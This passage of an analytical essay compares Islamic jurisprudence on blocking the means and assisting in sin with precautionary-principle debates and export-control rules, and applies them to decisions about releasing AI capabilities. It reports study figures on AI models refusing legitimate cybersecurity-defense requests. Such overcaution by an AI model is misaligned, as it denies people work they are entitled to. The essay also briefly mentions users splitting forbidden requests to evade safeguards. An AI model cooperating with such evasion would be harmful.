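In *The Tenth Source*, his chapter on Malik, Abu Zahra reads blocking the means as a doctrine about results, so a good motive doesn't excuse an act that leads to harm. Besides the verse on insulting idols, he cites Quran 2:104, which told Muslims to stop saying *ra'ina* to the Prophet. They meant no harm by it, but others were using the same word to insult him.

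Ibn al-Qayyim gives purpose more weight, since one of his classes consists of permissible acts used for a forbidden end. The usual example is a marriage arranged so that a couple can remarry after a final divorce. A second man agrees to marry the woman and then divorce her. In a well-known tradition, the Prophet cursed both this man and the original husband.

Abu Zahra's reading fits this case poorly. A woman who remarries in earnest, divorces and goes back to her first husband has done nothing wrong, although the events are the same and only the purpose differs. Abu Zahra could answer that the practice itself is harmful, because a final divorce is no longer final if couples can arrange a marriage to get round it. But a judge would still have to find out which marriages were arranged for that purpose.

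Al-Shafi'i avoids that inquiry by applying the law to the outward form of a transaction, so the second marriage is valid, at least if the couple did not write their plan into the contract. But his school does consider purpose when it judges the person. *Defining Shariah Boundaries* (Abdullah, Ab Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the school's preferred opinion forbids selling grapes to someone the seller knows or suspects will make wine, and only disapproves of the sale if the seller is in doubt.

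### Tricks and means

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy distinguishes a means from a trick because only a trick requires deliberate intention. The arranged marriage is a trick because the couple take lawful steps to get round a rule. A means can be blocked by showing where it is likely to lead, without the proof of what people were trying to do that is needed to show a trick.

An AI user who splits a forbidden request into ten harmless-looking ones is using a trick to evade a restriction, and the company that sold him access has supplied a means of doing so without planning to evade anything itself.

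The academy's disputed class of means also involves intention. In these cases, a person's intention seems sound, but the act arouses suspicion because people often misuse it. The suspicion is based on what people usually want, and this person may want something else.

*The Tenth Source* describes how early Muslims let a woman inherit from a husband who had irrevocably divorced her during his final illness, because he might have been trying to disinherit her. They didn't need proof that he was. The ruling removed what he might have hoped to gain without finding him guilty of anything. A company that suspects a user can do much the same by withholding one dangerous answer and leaving the account open.

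### The price-cutter and al-Shatibi's actor

Abu Zahra discusses a trader who lowers his prices to harm a competitor. The trader sins before God, but nobody can have his sales annulled, because his customers pay less and prices in general may fall.

An AI company might give away a good model to ruin a rival that charges for one. Its motive is no reason to take the model away from the people who benefit from it. If the model also helps poisoners, that may be a reason to take it away, but the reason would be just as good if the company had acted out of generosity.

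Al-Shatibi considers someone who wants to benefit himself and also to harm another person, in a case where the public neither gains nor loses. For al-Shatibi, whether the law should forbid the act depends on whether the man could get the same benefit without harming the other person. If he could, the act is forbidden, because only a wish to do harm explains his choice. If he has no other way, his interest comes first and the act is allowed, though it is still wrong for him to aim at the harm.

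This test replaces a question about someone's mind with a question about his options, which other people can check. It also gives a clue to the price-cutter's motive. A shopkeeper who buys goods for $8 and sells them for $9 earns money whatever happens to his rival. If he sells them for $6, he loses $2 on each sale and is most likely to profit overall if the rival closes. But he may be clearing old stock, so the low price doesn't prove his motive.

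### Assistance in sin

Shi'i jurists do not accept blocking the means as a doctrine, but they address many of the same cases with a rule against assisting in sin. In *Sad al-Dharāʾiʿ*, a 2025 paper from the Al-Mahdi Institute in Birmingham, Hobballah and Khaki treat this rule as part of a distinct Shi'i way of reasoning about causes and prohibitions. The rule is based on Qur'an 5:2, which forbids believers to cooperate in sin and aggression. Because the rule concerns someone who helps another person sin, jurists have to decide what the helper must know or want before he shares in the wrong.

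Nozari Ferdowsieh, Nazarian Lenji and Omidfard (2024), in *Jurisprudential Analysis of Intention in Realization of Complicity to Crime*, describe two positions on whether a helper must intend the wrong. The nineteenth-century jurist Ansari said most jurists held that the helper need not. Supporters of this view cite a tradition that condemns anyone who helps to kill a believer with even half a word, and point out that such a person may not have wanted a death. They also argue that a seller who knows what his buyer will do has made the wrong possible. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led Iran's 1979 revolution, is usually counted among the supporters of this view.

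Nozari Ferdowsieh and colleagues prefer to require proof of intention before convicting a helper, because people sometimes help a criminal who has deceived or threatened them, or help while trying to do good. It would also be odd to convict a helper without proving intention when the main offender's guilt depends on it. A Shi'i manual of rulings, *Transactions (Part I of III)*, is more lenient towards sellers than Ansari's majority. It forbids selling a lawful thing for the purpose of a forbidden use, but allows the sale if the seller only knows that the buyer plans such a use.

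The two positions are closer than they look, because Nozari Ferdowsieh and colleagues often treat knowledge as equivalent to intention. It then matters how specific the knowledge is. They mention that some jurists would let a seller go ahead if he knows in general what his buyer does but not what will happen to these particular goods. An AI company typically knows even less about a given user.

Izanloo, Masoudi and Peik Herfe (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of “The Rule of Assisting in Sin”*, argue that someone assists in a wrong only if he knows about it and it happens. If he knows but the wrong never happens, he deserves blame for his bad will but has not assisted. He is normally not responsible for a wrong he didn't know about. They give the example of a web-hosting company, which must stop serving a gambling site as soon as it learns what the site is for.

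They make an exception when the helper is certain of a wrong within a small, definite group. Suppose a developer has given five security firms access to a powerful model and learns that criminals have stolen one firm's password, but not which firm's. The developer should suspend all five until it finds out. But suspending a million users because some of them must be criminals would be absurd. The condition that the wrong must actually happen is meant for assigning blame afterwards, so it doesn't help someone decide whether to release a capability.

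Abu Hanifa took a permissive position. Abdullah and colleagues report that he allowed a Muslim to lease a house to a non-Muslim who would run it as a tavern, reasoning that the sin depended on the tenant's choice. Even his followers disagreed with him about the lease.

According to *An exploration into the concept of assisting with sin's* (2015), Ansari also asked whether the only benefit of the help was a forbidden one, a test that often makes it unnecessary to ask about motives. The same study uses the helper's intention to decide cases that common usage doesn't settle. A program that checks whether stolen credit cards still work fails Ansari's test because it has no permitted benefit, but a general coding assistant passes, so someone has to look at what the people involved want.

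### The developer, the user and the typical user

In an AI case, the intentions that count are those of the developer and the users. An individual user's intentions are relevant to whether the developer should answer him, and the typical user's to whether the capability should be open to everyone.

The developer's intention is often the easiest to establish, because the company leaves evidence in its advertisements, internal messages and choice of training data. The typical user's intention means the share of users who want to cause harm, which the company can estimate from a sample without identifying any of them. The individual user's intention is the hardest to know, and a company that decides request by request needs it most.

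### What a developer can observe

A company that runs a model on its own servers can see a user's stated purpose, account history and, if it checks, identity. How useful each is depends on how differently malicious and honest users behave. Suppose that 1% of the people who ask for a certain kind of attack code are malicious. This figure and the others in this table are invented.

| What the company learns | Malicious users of whom this is true | Honest users of whom this is true | Share of such users who are malicious |
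|---|---|---|---|
| The user states a good purpose | 90% | 90% | 1% |
| The account's history looks like preparation for an attack | 60% | 2% | 23% |
| The user passes a check of identity and employer | 5% | 80% | 0.06% |

The company can't learn anything here from a stated purpose, because anyone can type one. Malicious users are thirty times as likely to have the history, but honest users are so much more numerous that about three quarters of the people who have it are honest.

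*Magnet* (2026) gives the example of a user who introduces a worrying question by saying he is a student with a class project. It proposes separately tracking what a user has become able to do over many sessions, which would also catch someone who splits up a forbidden request. But an honest defender may learn the same things, so this method measures how dangerous a user could be without revealing his motive.

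*Inference-Layer Security* (2026) also recommends looking at more than a single request, since one request may trip a safety filter because of curiosity, a typing error or a first attempt to break the safeguards. It suggests tracking signals such as how many refusals a user accumulates and when their requests arrive. Regular timing may indicate an automated program, but it can't show what the program is for.

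The company loses all of this when it publishes the weights. It could ask for identification before the first download, but people can then copy the file. Even when the company hosts the model, it may have only a partial view. Botcrawl reports that OpenAI may limit access to its more permissive cybersecurity models when customers' data is not kept or when customers come through another company's platform.

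### When two people send the same request

A model that receives only the text of a request can't systematically treat an attacker and a defender differently if both send the same words. To treat them differently, the company has to use other information it has.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests that students sent to AI models while defending computer systems in a competition. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused, deflected or evaded 12.2% of them. The rate was 30.5% for requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% for the rest.

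Students who said they were authorized were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the others. Riskier requests may explain some of that difference but probably not all of it, because the rate fell to 13.7% when the researchers rewrote the same requests without the claim. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. The study also included no attackers, so it can't show how many of them the refusals would have stopped.

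*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, most of them newer, on 115 tasks, each in a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version. Models with similar average safety differed considerably in how often they were safe on all three versions of a task. The wording of each version reveals its intent, and human reviewers almost always agreed with the intent labels. The benchmark therefore measures how well models respond to intentions that users disclose, and does not show how they would respond to a careful criminal who keeps his intention hidden.

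OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) proposes judging whether the answer is safe instead of what the user seems to intend. This is close to Abu Zahra's position. On dual-use topics, the model might give a general answer and leave out dangerous detail. But Uppaal and colleagues found that general answers to the original question were often unsafe too. Answers that turned the request into a safer task and addressed that task concretely were unsafe much less often.

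Al-Shatibi's question about alternatives may explain why this works. A person who wants to know whether his server has a known flaw can use a program that checks the server's version, so he doesn't need a working attack. If he insists on one, he may be malicious, or he may need it to prove that a repair worked.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example in which the default model refuses a request for attack code and offers safer help, while a vetted defender who makes the same request gets the code. OpenAI says it also needs confidence about which systems a user is targeting and whether he has permission. Knowing a user's name and employer doesn't establish either, since a real security engineer can still attack a stranger's website.

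### When intention changes the decision

The break-even probability of harm is the benefit divided by the harm, *B*/*H*. A thief's profit should not count as a benefit, so for a user known to be malicious, *B* is close to zero and even a small chance of harm justifies refusal. The same applies to a developer of a product whose only purpose is harm. But a developer's good intentions change neither *B* nor *H*, so they are no reason to demand stronger evidence before restricting its product.

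The typical user's intention should not change the threshold either. It is already part of the estimated probability of harm, so a regulator who also lowered the threshold because many users are malicious would count their malice twice.

A legitimate need can raise the threshold, because it increases *B*. A hospital that must test its own network gains more from attack code than someone who is merely curious, so refusing the hospital should require a higher probability of harm.

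Otherwise, intention should mostly decide who gets access. Suppose the attack code in the table is worth $500 to an honest user and lets a malicious user do $200,000 of damage he could not otherwise do. With no information except the request, the expected harm is 1% of $200,000, or $2,000, so the company should refuse. For a user who has passed the check, the expected harm is about $126, so the company should answer, even though the capability and the standard are the same. If the company published the code, or a model that writes it for anyone, it could no longer distinguish between users, and the 1% would apply.

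Checking people's intentions is not enough when the harm is extreme. Suppose one in a thousand malicious users would use an answer to cause a $100 billion catastrophe. The expected harm would still be about $63,000 per request from users who had passed the check. Very few honest researchers would get that much value from a single answer, so the company should refuse almost all of them, even though their intentions are good.

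## Weighing lost benefits, and the objections to precaution

When a company refuses a researcher's request, it prevents any harm the answer might have done, but also any good. An epidemic that began with an AI model would be widely reported, while hardly anyone would know that a vaccine had come a year late because a model refused to help. Critics accuse supporters of the precautionary principle of giving such visible harms more weight than lost benefits. Jurists who block the means could face the same accusation, although their converse doctrine, opening the means, takes lost benefits into account.

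### A weak version and a strong one

Governments adopted a weak version of the precautionary principle in the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under Principle 15, when there are threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures. A government may still refuse to take a measure it thinks costs too much.

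In 1998, the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, where they agreed on a stronger version of the precautionary principle. Their statement, given in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect. It puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. It also requires the decision to be open and democratic, and to consider all the alternatives, including no action.

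The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* notes that strong versions of the precautionary principle, unlike weak ones, aren't limited to serious or irreversible damage, and that they reverse the burden of proof.

Both versions respond to past delays in regulation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts that regulators often disregarded possible harms for lack of proof, as with asbestos and lung disease, and that proof often came too late to prevent severe damage.

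SEHN wants those responsible for an activity to "vouch for its harmlessness". Under such a burden, proponents have to prove safety only up to some threshold, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a common misconception that they need absolute certainty. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs 2011) defends placing the burden on firms partly because it requires them to research the risks. Without that requirement, a company that suspects its model is dangerous may prefer not to test it.

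The burden of proof can also be shared. Whoever wants a restriction would first have to show some evidence of serious harm, and the developer would then have to supply information about the system. This suits AI because outsiders can describe a threat, but usually only the developer has the usage records and the unreleased model.

### Threat, evidence and action

The philosophers Sandin and Manson noticed that most versions of the precautionary principle have three parts in common, which are a threat, some level of evidence for it, and an action. Changing any of these produces a different rule. For example, *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) quotes a version for catastrophes that requires only a scientifically plausible mechanism.

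| Rule | Threat | Evidence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Serious or irreversible damage | Less than full certainty will do, with no stated minimum | Do not postpone cost-effective measures because of uncertainty |
| Wingspread | Any harm to health or the environment | Less than full proof of cause and effect will do, with no stated minimum | Take precautions, and make the proponent prove safety |
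| Catastrophe version | A catastrophe | A scientifically plausible mechanism | Phase out the activity or restrict it significantly |
| Blocking the means, for probable harm | Something the law forbids | The harm is more likely than not | Forbid the means |

The Rio text specifies how much evidence a government can do without, but unlike al-Shatibi's grades for jurists, it sets no minimum. A regulator with only the Rio text could not tell a well-supported worry about an AI model from a poorly supported one.

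According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Randall adds that weaker evidence can justify a remedy if the remedy is likely to produce more evidence. For example, giving a biology model to fifty laboratories first limits the danger and lets the regulator learn much more about how people use the model than a ban would.

Some defenders of precaution would give more weight to signs of harm than to signs of safety. Critics reply that this distorts people's beliefs over time. Toxicologists have a better method, which is to take the dose that seems acceptable in animals and divide it, usually by 100, to get an acceptable dose for humans. The 100 is openly a safety margin rather than an experimental result. An AI regulator could similarly treat an untested model as if it were as dangerous as the most dangerous one tested so far, and drop that assumption once the developer has run its own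 tests.

### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong version of the principle gives no guidance because it forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. For example, a model that helps biologists design treatments could also help someone design a pathogen. Releasing it threatens people's health, but so does withholding it, since patients may die while they wait for a treatment. If any threat to health is enough to forbid an action, the regulator must forbid both.

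Sunstein thinks some precautions are sensible, such as buying smoke alarms or spending a lot of money to reduce a small chance of disaster. He objects to the precautionary principle because it seems to give an answer only when people leave out some of the risks.

He attributes this to several habits of mind. People dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain, so a harm from a new technology upsets them more than missing out on a benefit they never had. They also tend to believe that nature is benign, fear risks that come easily to mind, neglect probability and overlook the side effects of regulation. He also says that some people invoke the principle out of self-interest, such as European farmers who want to keep out American competitors. An AI company could likewise invoke it to keep out a rival.

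Randall replies that the paralysis arises only if any risk, however small, triggers the principle and acting is about as risky as not acting. Most versions of the principle require a serious threat, and in historical cases such as asbestos the risks were far from equal. This reply defends the Rio text well but the Wingspread statement less well, because the Wingspread statement sets no minimum for the threat.

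### Steel's reply: a remedy that passes its own test

Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, treats the objection as half of a dilemma. Critics say that the weak version of the principle is trivial, because no reasonable person demands certainty before taking precautions, and that the strong version is incoherent.

He finds most of the usual replies to the charge of incoherence inadequate. Requiring a minimum of evidence doesn't help if the evidence that the remedy does harm meets the same minimum. Considering only the danger at hand doesn't help either. A hospital that gives antibiotics before every operation prevents infections, but it can't reasonably ignore the resistant bacteria that may result. The argument that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it would count against regulating, because a regulation is something a government does.

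Steel answers with proportionality, which he divides into consistency and efficiency. For consistency, the regulator first chooses a safety target, then the least demanding standard of evidence at which the precautionary principle would not also rule out the remedy. Efficiency then means choosing, from the measures that pass, the one with the smallest drawbacks.

Suppose the target is that no decision about the biology model should cause 1,000 deaths. If a plausible story is enough evidence, the precautionary principle rules out both releasing the model and banning it, because people can tell a plausible story of 1,000 deaths from either decision. Suppose the regulator instead requires evidence from controlled trials. If trials show that the model helps novices towards making a pathogen, and nobody has comparable evidence that a ban would delay a treatment, the principle rules out only the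 release. The regulator could then ban the model, but if vetted access also meets the target and has fewer drawbacks, it is the more efficient choice.

The method works here because the attacks are better documented than the lost treatments. If the evidence for both were equally good, no standard of evidence would separate them, and the regulator would need a measure that avoids both harms. If there were none, the regulator would have to estimate how many people each option would kill.

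Steel also denies that the weak version is trivial, since companies and governments have often cited a lack of proof as a reason to wait. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he examined supposed cases of excessive precaution and found that many involved no regulation or only a mild measure, such as a warning label on products containing the sweetener saccharin. He concludes that delay is the more common error, because the people who gain from an activity are often influential and gain quickly, while the harm is uncertain or far off. AI companies fit this pattern fairly well. But withholding a widely useful model sacrifices far more benefit than labeling a sweetener does, so this history supports mild measures better than bans.

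### Gardiner's reply: only when little is lost

Gardiner starts from a rule called maximin, under which one chooses the option with the best worst case. The rule can be absurdly cautious. If one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5, maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. He therefore limits it to cases that meet four conditions:

- Nobody knows the probabilities of the outcomes, or any estimate of them is extremely insecure.
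- The people deciding care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

A request for a complete nerve agent recipe comes close to meeting all four conditions, because a novelist can do without one. A ban on general AI models clearly fails the second, since people care a great deal about what such models could do for medicine. It may also fail the first, since researchers can roughly estimate some of the steps to an attack.

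Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. Almost any sensible rule would recommend preventing a catastrophe when doing so sacrifices little, so agreement on such cases doesn't show what to do when prevention sacrifices a lot. This is a fair criticism of Gardiner's version as a general theory, but his version is still useful for sorting requests, because many of the most dangerous ones have little legitimate value.

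Another cautious rule, minimax regret, counts lost benefits directly. Regret is the difference between what one gets and the best one could have got in the circumstances, and the rule selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Hansson gives the example of a dying lake that people could treat with iron acetate. The lake's death has a value of −12, and the chemical's harm to animals −5. The regret is in brackets.

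| | The treatment saves the lake | The lake would recover anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the lake | −5 (0) | −5 (5) | −17 (5) |
| Do nothing | −12 (7) | 0 (0) | −12 (0) |

Under maximin, doing nothing is the better choice because its worst outcome is −12, compared with −17 for treating the lake. Under minimax regret, treating the lake is better because its maximum regret is 5, compared with 7 for doing nothing. A company deciding whether to release an AI tool for defending hospitals from attack faces a similar choice. The tool may do some damage, but withholding it is not automatically the cautious option.

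### Peterson's theorem

Peterson's objection is more abstract. In 2006 he proved that a precautionary rule contradicts other rules that most people would accept. In the version that Boyer-Kassem discusses, an outcome is "fatal" if it is worse than some cut-off point, and there are four conditions:

- *Precaution*: if one act is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, prefer the other, provided that the two fatal outcomes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely.
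- *Archimedes*: if a good outcome becomes more likely at the expense of a better one, some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.
- *Dominance*: if one act turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, do not prefer the other.
- *Total order*: it is possible to rank all the acts, and the ranking never goes round in a circle.

Nobody can satisfy all four, so Peterson gives up precaution as a rule for deciding what to do, though he thinks it could still guide what people believe.

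The trouble arises because Archimedes allows trade-offs between catastrophe and ordinary benefits, while precaution does not. Suppose one AI model would cure a common cancer but has a 2% chance of causing an epidemic, and another would only improve people's emails and has a 1% chance of causing the same epidemic. If 2% counts as sufficiently more than 1%, precaution requires choosing the second model, so anyone who finds the first acceptable rejects precaution.

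Boyer-Kassem makes three replies. First, Peterson assumes that people can list all the possible outcomes, whereas many defenders of precaution care most about surprises, such as the damage that refrigerant gases did to the ozone layer. Second, the Archimedes condition assumes that benefits can make up for catastrophes, which believers in precaution deny. Third, Peterson's rule compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act, so a model with five separate 2% routes to catastrophe could rank above a model with a single 3% route.

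Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that the problem remains despite the second reply. He proves a similar contradiction without assuming that people can rank all their options. Instead, he needs only one pair of options in which the one sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe is still acceptable, and few people would deny that such a pair exists.

Stewart suggests considering trade-offs first and precaution second. A decision-maker first keeps every option that is best on at least one reasonable estimate of the probabilities, then uses a cautious rule to choose among them. For example, the earlier model has an expected harm of $150 to $3,750 per user each year, and the filter prevents 80% of the harm but loses 1% of the benefit. Suppose the model is worth $500 a year to each user.

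| Option | Net benefit per user if the low estimate is right | Net benefit per user if the high estimate is right |
|---|---|---|
| Release without the filter | $350 | −$3,250 |
| Release with the filter | $465 | −$255 |
| Withhold the model | $0 | $0 |

Releasing the model without the filter is never best, so we can rule it out. Releasing it with the filter is best on the low estimate and withholding it is best on the high one, so under a cautious rule we would withhold it. But if the model were worth $1,000 to each user, releasing it with the filter would be best on both estimates, and we wouldn't need the cautious rule. Lost benefits count fully in the first step, when we compare the options on each estimate, and precaution matters only if the best option depends on which estimate we use.

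### Does a possible catastrophe change the burden of proof for AI?

Stewart mentions AI as an example of deep uncertainty, asking whether slowing research would help prevent human extinction or would delay better lives for millions of people.

In June 2026, AbuTaleb and colleagues called for action before the harm is clear. They argue that societies assessed social media too late, after people had formed habits and companies had come to depend on growth. They partly blame Section 230, a 1996 US law that protects platforms from liability for most of what their users post. They think generative AI is spreading faster than social media did and concentrating more power. They also say that competition discourages restraint, and cite the AI company Anthropic's retreat from its self-imposed safety limits. If they are right, waiting for proof is risky, because restrictions become harder to introduce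 as people come to rely on a technology.

Critics of precaution argue that innovation depends on trial and error, and that many inventions that made people safer required someone to take risks. AI restrictions already block some useful work. For example, the student defenders in Campbell and colleagues' study met refusals, and the time defenders lose this way helps attackers.

The strongest argument for shifting the burden compares the worst result of each mistake. McKinnon argues this way about the climate: unnecessary precautions waste money, while failing to take necessary ones could make it very hard for anyone to survive. For AI, an unnecessary restriction may also lead to deaths. Suppose banning the biology model would delay by one year a treatment that saves 2,000 lives a year, and releasing it would add a 1% chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The epidemic is the worse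 outcome, but the expected toll is 1,000 lives from the release and 2,000 from the ban. If the chance of an epidemic were 3%, the release would be worse, with an expected toll of 3,000.

If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, a one in four million chance of it would match those 2,000 lives. Almost any story about extinction would then justify a ban, and almost any story in which the model prevents extinction would justify its release. The philosopher Hopster therefore requires a catastrophe to meet a minimum of plausibility before anyone takes precautions against it. With such a minimum, developers can reasonably be required to investigate and report a possible extinction risk, but that possibility alone isn't enough to decide whether the model should exist.

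Irreversibility is a better reason to treat harms and lost benefits differently. When people expect to know more later, economists place extra value on choices that can be undone. A company that withholds a model's weights now can publish them next year, but it can't recall them once people have copied them. Patients who die in the meantime for lack of the model are also an irreversible loss, so this extra value has a limit.

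### Does preventing harm come first?

Islamic law has a maxim that preventing harm takes precedence over securing benefits. It is one of Malik's reasons for blocking frequent harm. AbuTaleb and colleagues apply the maxim to an AI system that could improve children's education but might also show them harmful content, and conclude that preventing the harm has priority.

Taken literally, the maxim leads to Sunstein's paralysis. A school that must avoid every risk of harmful content would have to give up the AI system, the internet and part of its library. What the maxim forbids also depends on how people describe a loss. A child who never learns to read properly can be described as missing a benefit or as suffering a harm. If it is a harm, the maxim forbids withholding the system as well as using it.

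Jurists can't have meant it so literally, because they let people grow grapes and dig wells. A more reasonable reading is that the maxim settles close cases, when harm and benefit are about equal or the evidence doesn't show which is greater. It would then serve the same purpose as Stewart's second step. On this reading, the school would compare how much the children learn with how often they see something harmful, and check whether a filter removes most of the problem.

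### Opening the means

A jurist can use the principle of opening the means to resist the paralysis, because it treats giving up some benefits as neglecting a duty. *The Tenth Source* quotes al-Qarafi's example that someone who must make the pilgrimage must also travel to Mecca. Likewise, if a government must protect its people from disease, it must also make the necessary research possible.

*The Tenth Source* also uses crafts as an example. A society can't do without them, so the community has a duty to make sure they exist, but not everyone has to be a craftsman. Similarly, a duty to develop vaccines may require giving some scientists a powerful biology model, but it doesn't require giving everyone one. The doctrine therefore fits vetted access well but gives less support to publishing the weights.

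Weighing harms can even make a forbidden act lawful. A person may pay a bribe to stop someone from committing a wrong that would do more harm than the payment. A community too weak to defend itself may pay a hostile state not to attack. In both cases, *The Tenth Source* compares the harm of the payment with the harm it prevents. By the same reasoning, a security laboratory could write attack code that is normally forbidden if doing so prevents a worse attack.

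But nearly every capability leads to something good for somebody, so people could apply this doctrine as loosely as others apply blocking the means. At one point *The Tenth Source* calls an act desirable if it often leads to benefit, even when it usually doesn't. A developer who relied on that definition could justify almost any release. The evidence for benefits should meet the same standard as the evidence for harms. A company that says its model will speed up vaccines should be able to show which step it speeds up and by how much, for instance in a trial with working scientists.

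### How the balancing method ranks goods

AbuTaleb and colleagues also offer a method for weighing goods and harms, which they call the jurisprudence of balancing. It covers choices between two benefits, between two harms, and between a benefit and a harm that come together. It doesn't apply to anything Islamic law clearly forbids. They set five conditions for using it:

- Scholars must know the law's objectives and maxims.
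- They must check that an old legal category really fits the new case.
- They must understand how the technology works and what it does in practice.
- They must consider the long-term consequences.
- They must decide what has priority.

The last condition relies on several rankings. What is obligatory comes before what is only recommended, and necessities come before improvements. Harm to whole communities matters more than harm to individuals, and threats to life are more urgent than matters of convenience. Definite harms outweigh speculative benefits. Adopting AI is less urgent if people have a good alternative to it.

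The method works best when these rankings agree, but they often don't. If a surveillance system slightly reduces the privacy of a whole city and saves three lives, ranking by scope puts the city's privacy first, while ranking by severity puts the three lives first. AbuTaleb and colleagues discuss facial recognition, which can help police find missing children but also help a state persecute a minority. They say that scholars must determine which choice does less harm overall, but the rankings don't show how. Ranking life above property doesn't help either when lives are at stake on both sides, as with the biology model, so someone has to estimate how many are at stake on each.

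A strict ranking would also be too strong. If any risk to life outweighed any amount of convenience, driving to a restaurant would never be justified. People evidently trade some kinds of goods for others, and a ranking doesn't specify how much of one good is worth giving up for another.

Their main example is the rule that AI may not issue religious rulings on its own. They class easier access to rulings as an improvement and the accuracy of religious guidance as a necessity, so accuracy takes priority. The restriction is proportionate, since they would still let AI retrieve settled rulings and help scholars with research. But the result depends on the classification, which is open to doubt. They acknowledge that many Muslims in places with few scholars would have no guidance without AI. For those people, access looks more like a necessity.

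The paper also treats uncertainty inconsistently. It ranks definite harms above speculative benefits, but new AI capabilities often have fairly definite benefits and speculative harms. By the same reasoning, the definite benefits would seem to count for more, yet the paper's case against AI rulings rests partly on harms that may never happen.

### A rare or unmeasured catastrophe

The precautionary principle and blocking the means differ most on catastrophes that are very unlikely, or whose probability nobody can estimate. Al-Shatibi's scale permits an act that rarely causes harm, and gives no ruling when there are no cases to show how often harm follows. Ibn Taymiyya and some others are stricter about rare harm, but their rules are additions to the scale. Defenders of precaution think their principle is needed precisely when the probability is unknown.

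Suppose a scientist describes how a developer's new model could help someone make a pathogen more contagious, but nobody has tested whether it can. A jurist who applied al-Shatibi's scale strictly would permit the model, because suspicion alone does not displace the presumption of freedom. Under the Rio approach, a government could not use the lack of tests as a reason to delay a cheap safeguard. Gardiner would allow stronger measures if people lost little from them. Under the Wingspread statement, the developer would have to show that the model was safe before releasing it.

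The argument for precaution is stronger here, at least for the first step. When a single success could kill thousands of people, placing the harm on al-Shatibi's scale would require observing the deaths that the restriction should prevent. But the case for acting without a probability is much stronger for measures that impose a small burden than for those that impose a large one. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* raises problems for versions of the principle that go beyond cost-effective measures, and these versions can conflict with ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

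Al-Shatibi's demand for specifics helps decide which scenarios deserve even a minor precaution. The scientist should be able to name the steps from the model to the pathogen, and say which of them people have already carried out and which one remains untested. The developer could then limit that part of the model's abilities to a small group of vetted users while it tests the missing step. If the test shows the model gives real help, the evidence supports a stronger restriction. If it shows none, the researchers waiting for the model should get it.

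## How export controls decide about goods with civil and military uses

Officials who license exports rarely know how likely a particular machine is to end up in a weapons factory, but they still have to give the seller an answer. Over several decades, they have developed rules about how much evidence is enough. Under these rules, a government usually makes the seller ask for permission and then looks at the buyer, rather than permitting or forbidding a type of goods outright.

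### From the control list to the licence

A corrosion-resistant pump can move the ingredients of a fertilizer or of a nerve agent. A company that wants to sell such pumps abroad goes through roughly these steps:

1. The company compares the pump with a control list, which describes goods by features that anyone can measure. For some types of sealed pump made of resistant materials, the limit is a flow of 0.6 cubic metres an hour.
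2. If the pump is on the list, the company applies for a licence, unless the destination is exempt.
3. If the pump is not on the list, the company checks whether a catch-all rule applies. These rules can cover quite ordinary goods when the seller knows of a dangerous use or an official has warned of one.
4. Officials check who will use the pump and for what. They may ask whether the buyer's factory exists, who owns it and why it needs forty pumps. Then they grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions, such as a ban on resale.

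A list is predictable, but a weapons maker can get round it by ordering pumps that move 0.5 cubic metres an hour, which is below the listed threshold. The catch-all rule can cover those pumps too, but it requires sellers to judge whether their customers might use them to make weapons.

One licence can cover many sales. The European Union's Dual-Use Regulation (2021) provides for individual licences, which cover one exporter and one buyer, and global licences, which can cover several buyers or countries. It also provides for general licences, which any exporter may use for certain destinations if it meets the conditions. The regulation covers software and technology as well as machines. Emailing a controlled program to someone outside the EU counts as an export, and so does describing controlled technology to them over the telephone.

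### How sure the seller must be

The United States controls dual-use goods under its Export Administration Regulations. Several catch-all rules apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" of a forbidden use, such as work on chemical weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772* defines knowledge as being certain of a fact or aware of a high probability of it. Officials can infer this awareness if the exporter consciously disregarded the facts or deliberately avoided learning them. The legal blog NYU Compliance & Enforcement calls awareness of a high probability an equal alternative to actual knowledge.

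This is close to the jurists' prevailing probability, though "high" suggests more than 51%. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tried to remove the difference in *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004), an unadopted proposal to replace "high probability" with "more likely than not", judged by what a reasonable person would conclude. The bureau argued that little would change, because an exporter with reason to suspect a weapons use either applies for a licence or gives up the sale. Only 149 companies and other bodies applied for licences under the knowledge rules in 2003. That figure is a poor measure of how many suspicious orders there were, since it leaves out every seller who gave up the sale.

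The same proposal would have raised the number of published warning signs, or red flags, from 12 to 23. A typical red flag is a customer who buys a complicated machine but doesn't want anyone to install it. Like the buyer's trade in al-Shatibi's example of the winemaker, a red flag is a specific fact that the seller can point to.

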